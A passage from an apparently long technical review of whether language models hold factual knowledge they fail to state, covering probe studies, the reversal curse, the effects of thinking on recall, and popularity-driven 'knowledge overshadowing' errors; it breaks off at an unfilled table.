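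This pattern fits the idea that harder facts have larger gaps, but some of it results from how the advantage is calculated. The advantage is the linear model's correlation minus the written answers' correlation, so it would grow as the written answers got worse, even if the linear model were equally good on every statistic.

These gaps also probably don't consist of hidden facts. For most company variables, the linear model did equally well when the prompt contained only the company's name and no question. A hidden state that reflects a county's region and wealth could allow a decent estimate of overdue mortgages without containing the figure. Buckmann and colleagues describe the source as a general understanding of US counties.

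The errors of the two methods support this reading. The language model often wrote the exact population of a large county, but for other statistics it repeated a few mid-range values across many counties. The linear model gave more varied estimates but did not reproduce the exact figures. Its success shows that a language model's written answers can leave out useful information the model has, but not that the model knows each number.

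### When every sampled answer is wrong

Another way to measure difficulty is to sample many answers to the same question and count how many are right. By this standard, most of Gekhman and colleagues' questions were very hard, since none of the 1,000 samples was correct for 56% of them. With greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% correctly. The samples lacked the reference answer for 64% of questions, but some of these had a correct answer in different words, such as "Volvo" for "Volvo Buses".

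A few hundred more samples would probably have made little difference. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 samples added answers with a combined probability of only 0.003.

After the researchers added the missing reference answers, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, even though the model had never answered these correctly. They make up about 16% of the questions the model never answered correctly. The 7.2% given earlier is lower because it counts only questions where the reference answer's generation probability was also within a set limit.

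Chance cannot explain this. The number of answers the judge had to label implies that each question about a spouse had more than 200 different candidate answers, so a random score would rank the correct one first less than 0.5% of the time.

A more serious possibility is that the probe learned to favour names that look like database entries. In these questions, the reference answer was the only candidate the model had not written. The probe's correct training examples all matched the database's wording, while its wrong examples were sampled at a setting that makes odd answers more common.

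To check whether the probe had memorised useful facts, Gekhman and colleagues trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer, or on the average of the model's input representations of those words. These classifiers got 49 to 51% of new examples right, about the same as guessing (50%), while a probe on Qwen3-32B's hidden states got 64%. But a classifier that counts words learns little about names absent from its training data, so this control does not rule out that the probe favours a certain style of name.

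Villuri and colleagues found that such surface clues can matter a lot. When models generated their own answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on the hidden states. A similar baseline for the never-sampled answers would make the 9% figure much more convincing.

### Known, guessed and unknown answers

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often different methods pick a correct answer from the samples. The *oracle* in the table is a hypothetical perfect judge that picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

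| Method of choosing an answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest generation probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with reference answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
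| Oracle, without reference answer added | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 points. Picking the sample with the highest generation probability gains 1.1 points, so the hidden states add only about 1.4 points beyond what the output probabilities provide.

The difference between the probe and the oracle is much larger, at 20.6 points. It comes from questions where the model produced a correct answer at least once but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing. This is plausible, because an answer with a probability of 0.2% has about an 86% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples. A model that spreads its probability over hundreds of likely-sounding names will often include the right one without having learned the fact. However, the model may have learned some of these answers even though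 the probe missed them, and a better probe could find more.

Adding the reference answers raises the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points. Most of this gain presumably comes from answers that the model never sampled but the probe ranks first.

For the remaining questions, about 47%, the model never produced a correct answer, and the probe did not rank a correct answer first when the researchers supplied one. The model probably has not learned most of these facts, or has learned them too imprecisely to separate the right answer from similar names.

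Gemma has the largest relative gap in K, but the table shows that adding the reference answers raises its accuracy the least, by 3.9 points compared with 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral. The two measures can differ because K counts every pair of right and wrong answers, whereas accuracy depends only on which candidate ranks first.

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rankings of two correct and three wrong answers, which form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The first puts one correct answer at the top and the other at the bottom, so it picks a correct answer but orders only three pairs correctly. The second puts a wrong answer first and the two correct ones next, yet it orders four pairs correctly.

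Even when K is high, a probe may not pick out the correct answer from many candidates. If comparisons were independent, a correct answer that outscored each wrong one 90% of the time would outscore all of 20 wrong ones only 12% of the time. Ranking relations by K could therefore give a different order from ranking them by how many answers a probe can recover, as it does for models.

### Consistent and scattered errors

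Questions with equally few correct samples can differ in their wrong answers. A model may repeat one mistake or give a different name each time. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, before Gekhman and colleagues formally defined hidden knowledge. The paper used the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and their "Instruct" versions, which were trained further to follow instructions.

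The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. A question counted as *consistently incorrect* if the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. It counted as *two competing* if a right and a wrong answer each appeared at least five times and their counts differed by no more than five. It counted as *many answers* if the model gave more than ten different answers. Other groups were for refusals and mostly correct answers, and a question could fall into more than one group. Together the groups covered 96% of the errors made by Mistral-7B-Instruct.

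The model was consistently wrong about which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, answering "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. It gave more than 20 different names for the author of the novel *The Kill List*, and the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, appeared once.

Orgad and colleagues then used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. Each cell below gives accuracy with greedy decoding, followed by accuracy with the probe.

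| Pattern of sampled answers | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 98% → 91% | 88% → 89% | 98% → 95% | 93% → 92% |
| Two competing | 48% → 54% | 32% → 78% | 44% → 66% | 43% → 60% |
| Consistently incorrect, but correct at least once | 3% → 27% | 11% → 53% | 6% → 35% | 12% → 43% |
| Many answers, correct at least once | 38% → 38% | 23% → 56% | 46% → 54% | 28% → 52% |
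| All questions | 63% → 62% | 63% → 71% | 66% → 68% | 69% → 73% |

The probe helped most with consistently incorrect answers in three of the four models, and with two competing answers in Mistral-7B-Instruct. It did little for mostly correct answers, and in three models it made them slightly worse. The overall gains were larger in the Instruct models, and the base version of Mistral did not improve.

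However, greedy decoding is a very weak baseline for consistently incorrect answers. Questions are in that group because the model usually gives the same wrong answer, and greedy decoding tends to give that answer too. Choosing one of the 30 samples at random was right 15 to 22% of the time. Compared with random choice, the probe gained 7 to 38 points on consistently incorrect answers, 18 to 33 on two competing answers and 17 to 37 on many answers. In both base models, the gain was smallest for the consistently incorrect group. The evidence that hidden knowledge is concentrated in consistent mistakes therefore depends on the baseline.

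Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict which group a question belonged to from the hidden states of the greedy answer. These probes had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 for the group with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for the consistently incorrect group. It is thus much easier to tell from a model's hidden states that its answers are scattered than that it keeps making the same mistake. This fits the earlier finding that probes perform worst on errors based on learned associations.

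The study has two weaknesses that Gekhman and colleagues later tried to avoid. Its probe was trained on the models' own right and wrong answers to different questions, so it may partly detect which questions are hard. The study also used mostly simple text rules to label answers as correct, and Villuri and colleagues found that such labels can create a false signal for a probe to learn.

### Does the gap keep growing with difficulty?

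The gap cannot grow steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. When every sample is correct, a probe cannot improve on the model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of their questions for this reason, so their average gap is slightly larger than it would be for all questions. The probe ranked the right answer first for only about one in six of the questions that the model never answered correctly.

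The hardest questions still supplied many of the hidden answers because there were so many such questions, though most of them yielded none. Out of every 100 questions, the probe found about nine correct answers that the model never produced, while choosing among the model's own samples gave a net gain of only 2.5.

It is harder to say whether the gap peaks somewhere in between. Orgad and colleagues' largest gains came on questions where the right answer appeared among the samples but the model did not prefer it. For about 23% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, greedy decoding gave a wrong answer but at least one sample was correct. The probe's net gain on the samples equals about 11% of those questions, less than the 16% it recovered when no sample was correct. It may have recovered more than 11%, because the net gain subtracts any correct greedy answers it replaced with wrong ones. The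 studies also used different questions, probes and numbers of samples, so combining their results into one curve would be misleading.

Neither study settles whether models have more hidden knowledge when their mistakes are consistent than when they are scattered. Orgad and colleagues separated the two kinds of mistake, but when no sampled answer was correct, they did not add one, so the question counted as a failure for the probe. Gekhman and colleagues added the missing answers but did not make this distinction. A direct test would group the questions in the second study that had no correct sample by how often the most common wrong answer appeared.

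## How much does the form of the answer change the gap?

A fact can look hidden because of the form of answer the question requires. Long names are harder to write than short ones, and judging a proposed answer is usually easier than producing one. Studies can measure how much of the gap comes from form by changing the form of the answer while keeping the facts the same.

### Longer answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token tends to lower it. Suppose a right answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.2:

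$$P(\text{right}) = 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.108 \qquad\qquad P(\text{wrong}) = 0.2$$

Sampling would produce the wrong answer nearly twice as often as the right one, so generation probability ranks the pair wrongly. Normalising for length reverses the order:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(\text{right}) = 0.108^{1/3} \approx 0.476 \qquad\qquad P_{\text{norm}}(\text{wrong}) = 0.2$$

The model's knowledge is the same in both calculations. Greedy decoding would produce the right answer, provided no other first token scored above 0.3, because it compares one token at a time. The penalty also grows quickly with length. A six-token right answer with the same normalised score of 0.476 would have a probability of about 0.012.

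Normalisation can also favour wrong answers, as when it raised "BMW Group" above "Volvo" in the Volvo B58 example. The scores that Gekhman and colleagues report imply that "Volvo" counted as two tokens and "BMW Group" as three, perhaps because an end marker counts as one. Normalising therefore takes the square root of the probability for "Volvo" but the cube root for "BMW Group". If "Volvo Buses" also has three tokens, its normalised score of 0.001 implies a probability of about one in a billion. Even a million samples would probably have missed it.

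A probe produces one score per answer, however many tokens the answer has. Comparing that score with generation probability therefore mixes the effect of the information stored in the model with the effect of answer length. Tokenizers usually split unfamiliar names into more tokens, so obscure answers are longer on average, and some of the apparent effect of rarity could be an effect of length. Gekhman and colleagues' results do not show how large that part is.

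### Names and levels of detail

K is stricter than most users would be because it compares every correct wording with every wrong answer. Suppose a model answers "Volvo" 80% of the time, "BMW" 10% of the time and "Volvo Buses" almost never. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above "BMW" but "Volvo Buses" below it, so K is 0.5. A probe that ranks both correct wordings above "BMW" has a K of 1. The model then appears to have hidden knowledge of a fact that it usually states.

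Something similar happened in the real data. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing reference answers, K\* for generation probability fell in seven of the 12 combinations of model and relation. For some questions, the model had ranked another wording of the right answer above all the wrong answers, but had not ranked the reference wording above them all.

Strict grading can also create a gap by marking right answers as wrong. In Gekhman and colleagues' check, exact matching found only about 19 to 40% of the correct answers, but these figures overstate the problem for a typical question because they count each distinct answer only once. For questions about spouses, the models gave an estimated 3,426 distinct correct answers, of which 669 matched the reference exactly. In a few cases across the dataset, a model added different comments to the same name, such as "Helen. This answer relates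 to the Greek mythology context."

The models never gave the reference answer to 64% of questions, and never gave any correct answer to 56%. So for about 8% of questions, they answered correctly but never in the reference wording. Exact matching would have lowered the share of questions ever answered correctly from 44% to 36%, and a probe that ranked the reference answer first would have seemed to reveal more hidden knowledge than it did.

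Answers can also be right but too general. Calderon and colleagues asked whose activities the FBI's COINTELPRO programme had tried to subvert by placing an operative in the local Panthers organisation. GPT-5-mini answered "The Black Panther Party", but the reference answer was Fred Hampton, one of the party's leaders. The grader marked such answers as partly correct, and the researchers left them out of the main results. When they instead counted these answers as just over half correct, which is enough for a fact to pass, the share of facts that the model encoded but did not recall fell only from 25.8% to 24.0% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 33.7% to 32.4% for GPT-5. With a careful grader, differences in precision explain little of the gap in these models.

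### Producing an answer and judging one

Self-verification avoids the problem of length, because the model replies with one letter, "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. It beat generation probability in every setting and accounts for much of Llama's small gap, so much of the apparent gap between what Llama knows and what it says comes from judging an answer being different from producing one. This doesn't fully explain Gemma's gap, because Gemma's probe beat self-verification by 57%.

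The form of the verdict also matters. In early experiments, Gekhman and colleagues asked the models to rate each answer numerically, on scales such as 1 to 10, and the ratings performed poorly. The probe was less sensitive to the task, working about as well when the candidate answer appeared as the model's own reply as when the prompt asked the model to verify it. This suggests that the form of the task affects the model's output more than it affects the information in its hidden states.

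But judging an answer can draw on different knowledge than generating one, because the proposed answer is itself a clue. A model that reads "Volvo Buses" can use what it has learned about that company, including which buses it makes. When the model has to generate the name, it must start from "B58". A probe has the same advantage as self-verification, because it reads the hidden state after the model has processed the proposed answer.

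### Questions in reverse

Reversing a question shows how much such a clue can matter. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Tom Cruise when asked for her son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, describe this as a general failure in which a model that learns "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When then given the parent in each pair and asked for the child, it was right for only 33% of the pairs, although one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. Because GPT-4 had already named the parent in every pair, its accuracy on the same facts fell from 100% to 33%.

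The rarity explanation fits these failures better than competition from a more popular wrong answer. The parents are often obscure, and text about them presumably tends to name the famous child first. The right answers were celebrities, so a more popular wrong answer is unlikely to have caused the failures.

To control what the model had seen, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded 30 ways but always with the name and description in the same order. When the question followed that order, the model was right 50% of the time for facts with the name first and 97% for facts with the description first. When the question reversed the order, it was right 0.0% and 0.1% of the time. In reversed questions about name-first facts, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so the model's generation probabilities showed no detectable trace of the fact either.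 Yet the model could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt.

Calderon and colleagues found a smaller drop in recall on reversed questions for facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Recall was lower in reverse for every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the pattern held when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

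The penalty for reverse questions mostly disappeared in multiple choice. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

### Can multiple choice show two-way knowledge?

A model can answer a reverse question in multiple choice using only what it learned in the original direction. For example, one question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall who formed that band and match the names to those in the question. It doesn't need to recall the band's name from Paterson's.

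Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found strong evidence that models work this way. They fine-tuned six chat models on invented facts about people, some with the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of…") and others with the description first. The results for Llama-3-8B are typical. Its score on open questions is the share of the right answer's words that appeared in its reply. On multiple-choice questions, guessing would score 25%.

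| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | The name | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | The description (reverse) | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | The description | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description first | The name (reverse) | 4.9% | 28.1% |

Calderon and colleagues found that, for facts stated with the name first, the model did well on reverse questions in multiple choice even though it could hardly answer them in open-ended form. But for facts stated with the description first, it did little better than guessing in multiple choice, even on questions it could answer in open-ended form, which is the opposite of the usual gap.

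When the researchers asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, doing so 70 to 89% of the time even when the question gave a description and the training text had put the description first. Starting from a name works only if the model has learned to get from names to descriptions. If the models had only matched words that appeared together in training, the order should not have mattered, because both kinds of fact pair a name with a description.

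Other experiments suggest that a model may store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding parts of a statement and having the model fill them in. The methods worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. When the researchers never hid that entity, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets in this test. Inside the trained models, a fact and its reverse were far apart. For one of the methods, a linear classifier could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts.

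Training can teach a model to answer in the reverse direction. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models trained on both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data of a 1-billion-parameter model and raised its success rate on reverse questions from near zero to 50%.

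Calderon and colleagues are probably right that the information is present in the model, but a model that has stored a fact in one direction may not be able to retrieve it directly in the other. Calling this a failure of recall suggests that only the cue is missing. The same doubt applies to probes, since a high probe score for "Volvo Buses" could mean that the model can get from the company to the bus, when the question requires the reverse.

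Changing the wording of a question had much less effect than changing its direction. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without thinking. No difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the tests compared overall success rates, so wording could still affect which facts a model gets right.

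### What thinking recovers

Thinking changes the form of the answer more than any other feature does, because the model can write hundreds of words before giving its final answer. The table applies Calderon and colleagues' strict test of all four questions. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Encoded but not recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Share recovered |
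|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 21.5% | 64% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 25.8% | 14.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46.1% | 19.2% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 (prompted) | 29.9% | 10.3% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted) | 40.2% | 8.6% | 21% |

The first four models learned to think during training. GPT-4.1 and Gemma were only prompted to reason step by step, and they recovered less. The figures slightly overstate the benefit of thinking, because it also makes models fail on a few facts they could otherwise state.

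Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *From Storage to Access*. They gave two small Qwen models a few related facts with each question but removed any that contained the answer. Prompting the older model to reason barely changed its accuracy on TriviaQA, which was 51.2% with reasoning and 51.6% without. The newer model was trained to think, and turning on thinking raised its accuracy from 50.9% to 60.1%. The models differ in other ways, so this training may not be the only reason for the contrast.

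Even models trained to reason may not reason well when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling such models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their mathematics. Further training on TriviaQA, with rewards for correct answers, raised accuracy by 9.9% on that dataset but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions.

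### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Naming a book's author takes no reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help a model do it. *Thinking to Recall* tests two explanations with models that can answer with thinking on or off. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

Thinking raised the chance that at least one sampled answer was right. This advantage often grew with the number of samples, so thinking did more than make the model choose a likely answer more often. Breaking a question into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason, because questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

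One explanation is that thinking gives the model more computation, since each token it writes requires another pass through the network, whatever its content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it matched the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

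Some of this gain might have come from switching the model into its thinking mode, so the researchers also tried a single copy of the sentence. The long filler did better than the single copy, which is good evidence that the extra computation itself helps. But on SimpleQA, the benefit grew only until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, and then declined.

The other explanation is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's thoughts, removed any statement that gave the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. These facts worked better than meaningless text of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking across many samples.

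For example, with thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given that list without the tenth king, but not when given filler instead.

This evidence is persuasive but doesn't fully isolate priming. A list of the first nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers, so the model may be working by elimination. The researchers removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the right name could still appear elsewhere in the list of facts. The model might then recognise the answer instead of recalling it, which would make the test closer to multiple choice.

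It is also unclear which explanation matters more. *Thinking to Recall* attributes most of the gain to priming, because filler never matched real thinking when many answers were sampled. But the paper also reports accuracies for ordinary thinking of 27.9% on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with the filler results, filler alone produced about 77% of the improvement in single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA and 87% on EntityQuestions.

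Priming can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the checked facts in the model's thoughts were true, but only 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

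### The same facts in different formats

GPT-5's results show how much the format alone can change the gap. The table gives the share of encoded facts that the model failed to state. The figures for GPT-5 with thinking are approximate.

| What GPT-5 had to answer | Failed without thinking | Failed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Both direct questions | 17% | 5% |
| Both reverse questions | 26% | 7% |
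| All four questions | 35% | 13% |

The failure rate ranges from 5% to 35% across answer formats, even though the facts are the same. A claim that a model fails to generate a third of the facts its internal scores get right may therefore be true for one format and badly wrong for another.

The format seems to determine much of the gap's size, but the fact itself also helps determine whether the model fails to state it. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed in both directions on about 8% of encoded facts. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the figure would be about 4% (17% of 26%), so some facts are harder to state in either direction. Popularity also matters when the format is fixed, since Gemini-3-Pro failed more often on rare facts.

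The probe's lead is harder to divide in this way. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question, asked for a bare name and did not let the models think first. *Thinking to Recall* tested larger models and did not train a probe. Neither study shows whether thinking recovers the answers that a probe ranks first, so some of that hidden knowledge may be inaccessible only when a model has to answer at once.

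## Are the wrong answers usually more popular than the right ones?

A language model that hasn't learned who directed a film may guess a famous director. The wrong answer is then more popular than the right one, but the model has no hidden knowledge of the right one. Crowding out requires that the model has learned the right name and still gives a more popular one, so showing that wrong answers are popular isn't enough without evidence that the model had learned the right ones. If 60 of a model's 100 mistakes involve a more popular name, but it had learned the right answer in only 10 of the 100 cases, crowding out explains at most 10 mistakes.

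### Films, songs and birthplaces

Ni and colleagues compared models' mistakes with the right answers to questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on about 26,000 questions.

About 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, depending on the kind of question. About 20 to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the entity in the question in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. The table gives the ranges for the five open models.

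| Question | Accuracy | Wrong answer is more popular | Wrong answer co-occurs more with the question's entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21–72% | 48–64% | 4.5–10% |
| Performer of a song | 12–36% | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Birthplace of a player | 4–13% | 69–79% | 33–47% |

Wrong birthplaces are usually more popular than the right ones, but wrong directors and performers are more popular than the right ones only about half the time. Wrong directors and performers are also seldom more closely linked to the film or song than the right ones are. In eight of the ten combinations of open model and question type for films and songs, the median wrong answer shared no Wikipedia document with the film or song.

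The medians for ChatGPT's mistakes show how much the three kinds of question differ. Popularity here is the number of sitelinks.

| ChatGPT's mistakes | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Documents shared with the right answer | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Documents shared with the wrong answer | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
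| Distinct answers, as a share of mistakes | 79% | 82% | 13% |

ChatGPT's wrong directors were typically much less popular than the right ones, the opposite of what we would expect if famous names crowded out correct answers. ChatGPT answered 94% of the film questions correctly, so these mistakes come from a small and unusually hard set of questions. Missing data may also have lowered the median popularity of the wrong answers. Later in the study, the researchers assigned a popularity of zero to names they could not find in Wikidata. If they did the same here, invented or misspelt names would count as very obscure.

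The wrong birthplaces look more like guesses. ChatGPT gave only about 1,150 different cities in nearly 8,700 wrong answers. A large city is a sensible guess when a model has little information about a player, and all six models were least accurate on these questions. Ni and colleagues also conclude that models favour popular answers most in areas where they have the least knowledge.

### How popular would a random guess be?

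If a model picked its wrong answers at random from a pool of similar names, and the right answers were typical of that pool, the wrong answer would be more popular than the right one about half the time. That is roughly what happened for films and songs.

For birthplaces, the wrong answer is more popular than the right one well over half the time, but the choice of questions could explain part of that. Models make more mistakes when the right answer is obscure. The median birthplace had 132 sitelinks when ChatGPT was right and 75 when it was wrong. If the right answers to the questions a model gets wrong are, on average, more popular than only 30% of the names in the pool, a model that picked its wrong answers at random, with no preference for famous names, would still pick a more popular name 70% of the time.

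Researchers could check for this by comparing each right answer with a wrong answer the model gave to a different question of the same kind. If these swapped answers were more popular than the right answers as often as the original wrong answers were, the pattern would reflect the names the model tends to produce whatever the question, and would not show that a specific wrong answer had displaced the right one.

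### Confidence in popular mistakes

Ni and colleagues also asked whether models are more confident in popular mistakes. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, then computed its rank correlation with co-occurrence, controlling for the popularity of the question's entity and of the answer.

Across the six models, the correlation for wrong answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. It was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models. For birthplaces, the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because players and cities appear together in so few documents.

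This correlation fits crowding out, because a strong rival should receive a high probability. It also fits guessing, because a model that has often seen a producer's name near a film's title may confidently name the producer as the director without ever having learned who directed it. The correlation concerns only the answer the model gave, so it doesn't show whether the model knew the right one. Ni and colleagues also point out that their findings are correlational and do not show that popularity causes the errors.

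Popularity can still help correct a model's confidence. The researchers trained a small network to use the model's confidence and the three popularity measures to predict whether an answer was right. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

A network that received only the model's confidence reached a calibration error of 0.052, so most of that second improvement did not come from popularity. Adding co-occurrence mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.840 to 0.877.

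It helped because right answers tend to co-occur with the question's entity much more than wrong answers do. For films, a cut-off on co-occurrence distinguished right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time, compared with 82% for a cut-off on the model's confidence. This counts against crowding out, because co-occurrence would be a poor guide if most mistakes came from wrong directors with stronger links to the film than the true director had.

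### The law of knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* uses artificial data to control how often a model sees the right answer and its rival. The researchers paired groups of similarly worded statements. Each pair has a popular group of m statements and a rarer group of n statements, with a different answer for each group.

One of their examples uses questions about where events took place. Five statements describe different events and give "Dubai" as the answer, while one describes another event and gives "Istanbul", so m/n is 5. If the model answers "Dubai" when asked about the Istanbul event, the popular answer has overshadowed the rarer one. The error rate R compares how often this happens with how often the model gives the popular answer where it belongs:

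$$R = \frac{P(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{rarer question})}{P(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{popular question})}$$

If a model says "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 18% of the Istanbul events, R is 0.18/0.90 = 0.2.

The researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They found that R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio:

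$$R = \alpha \log\frac{m/n}{c}$$

Here α and c are constants fitted to the results. In this formula, multiplying the ratio by a given factor always adds the same amount to R. If R is 0 when the two groups are equally common and 0.2 at a ratio of 5:1, it will be 0.4 at 25:1 and about 0.57 at 100:1. R would reach 1 at about 3,000:1, and real names can easily differ in popularity by more than that. The line has to flatten eventually, because an R above 1 would mean that the popular answer was more common where it is wrong than where it is right, which can hardly happen.

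The same kind of formula holds for the length of the shared wording. The longer that wording is, the more easily the model fails to use the word that should determine the answer. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", that word is "singer", and the other six words are shared with sentences about other famous North Koreans. Counting each word as one token, the relative length is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. One model completed the sentence with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician.

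R also rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise more readily from popular patterns, at the expense of rarer ones.

### How well does the law predict real errors?

The researchers fitted the law to the models trained on random tokens, then used it to predict error rates in other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points if the actual rate were 50%.

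However, the researchers controlled how often each fact appeared, and they say that measuring the popularity of real knowledge precisely is still an open problem. The 8.0% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the law would predict a finished model's mistakes about films or companies.

The paper gives a few examples from finished models. OLMo named Albert Einstein when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but answered 50% when the question included more of the usual description of the thought experiment. These cases illustrate the effect of shared wording, but they are too few to test a formula. The prompt also stated that the cat was dead, so that mistake has more to do with attention to the question than recall of a stored fact.

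Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, found that the effect can be temporary. They trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar artificial data and measured R after each pass. R often approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%.

They explain this through the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Popular statements account for most of the loss at first, so training mainly improves the model's answers on those. Once the model has learned them, rarer statements make up much of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the model's answers on those too. R therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the ratio of popular to rare statements.

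Larger models began to make overshadowing errors sooner but also recovered faster. This qualifies the original claim that larger models are more prone to these errors, since a large model could look worse early in training and better later. A higher ratio of popular to rare facts also led to faster recovery, but Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare facts to learn.

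These dynamics make it harder to treat overshadowing as evidence of hidden knowledge. A model that has seen the Istanbul statement but not yet learned it will answer "Dubai", because that is the usual answer to questions with the same wording. The error disappears once the model learns the rarer fact. The overshadowing measure cannot distinguish a model that hasn't yet learned "Istanbul" from one that has learned it but still answers "Dubai".

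Huang and colleagues found an example that looks more like crowding out. When they removed many of the connections inside a fine-tuned model, it switched from the popular answer to the right one. This suggests some information about the right answer was already in the model. But they chose how many connections to keep by searching for the number that most favoured the right answer over its rival, so the result is weaker evidence than a probe's success on new facts.

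### Errors on facts that the model knows

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tests more directly whether the model had learned the relevant facts. The researchers paired scientists with similar careers and wrote 2,925 short descriptions. Each description fits both scientists in a pair except for one fact that is true of only one of them, and the model has to choose between the two names.

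For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten until it adds that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked whether each man had received the prize. A model that answers both questions correctly has the information it needs to choose Witten.

| Model | Errors overall | Both facts right | Errors when both facts were right | Errors otherwise |
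|---|---|---|---|---|
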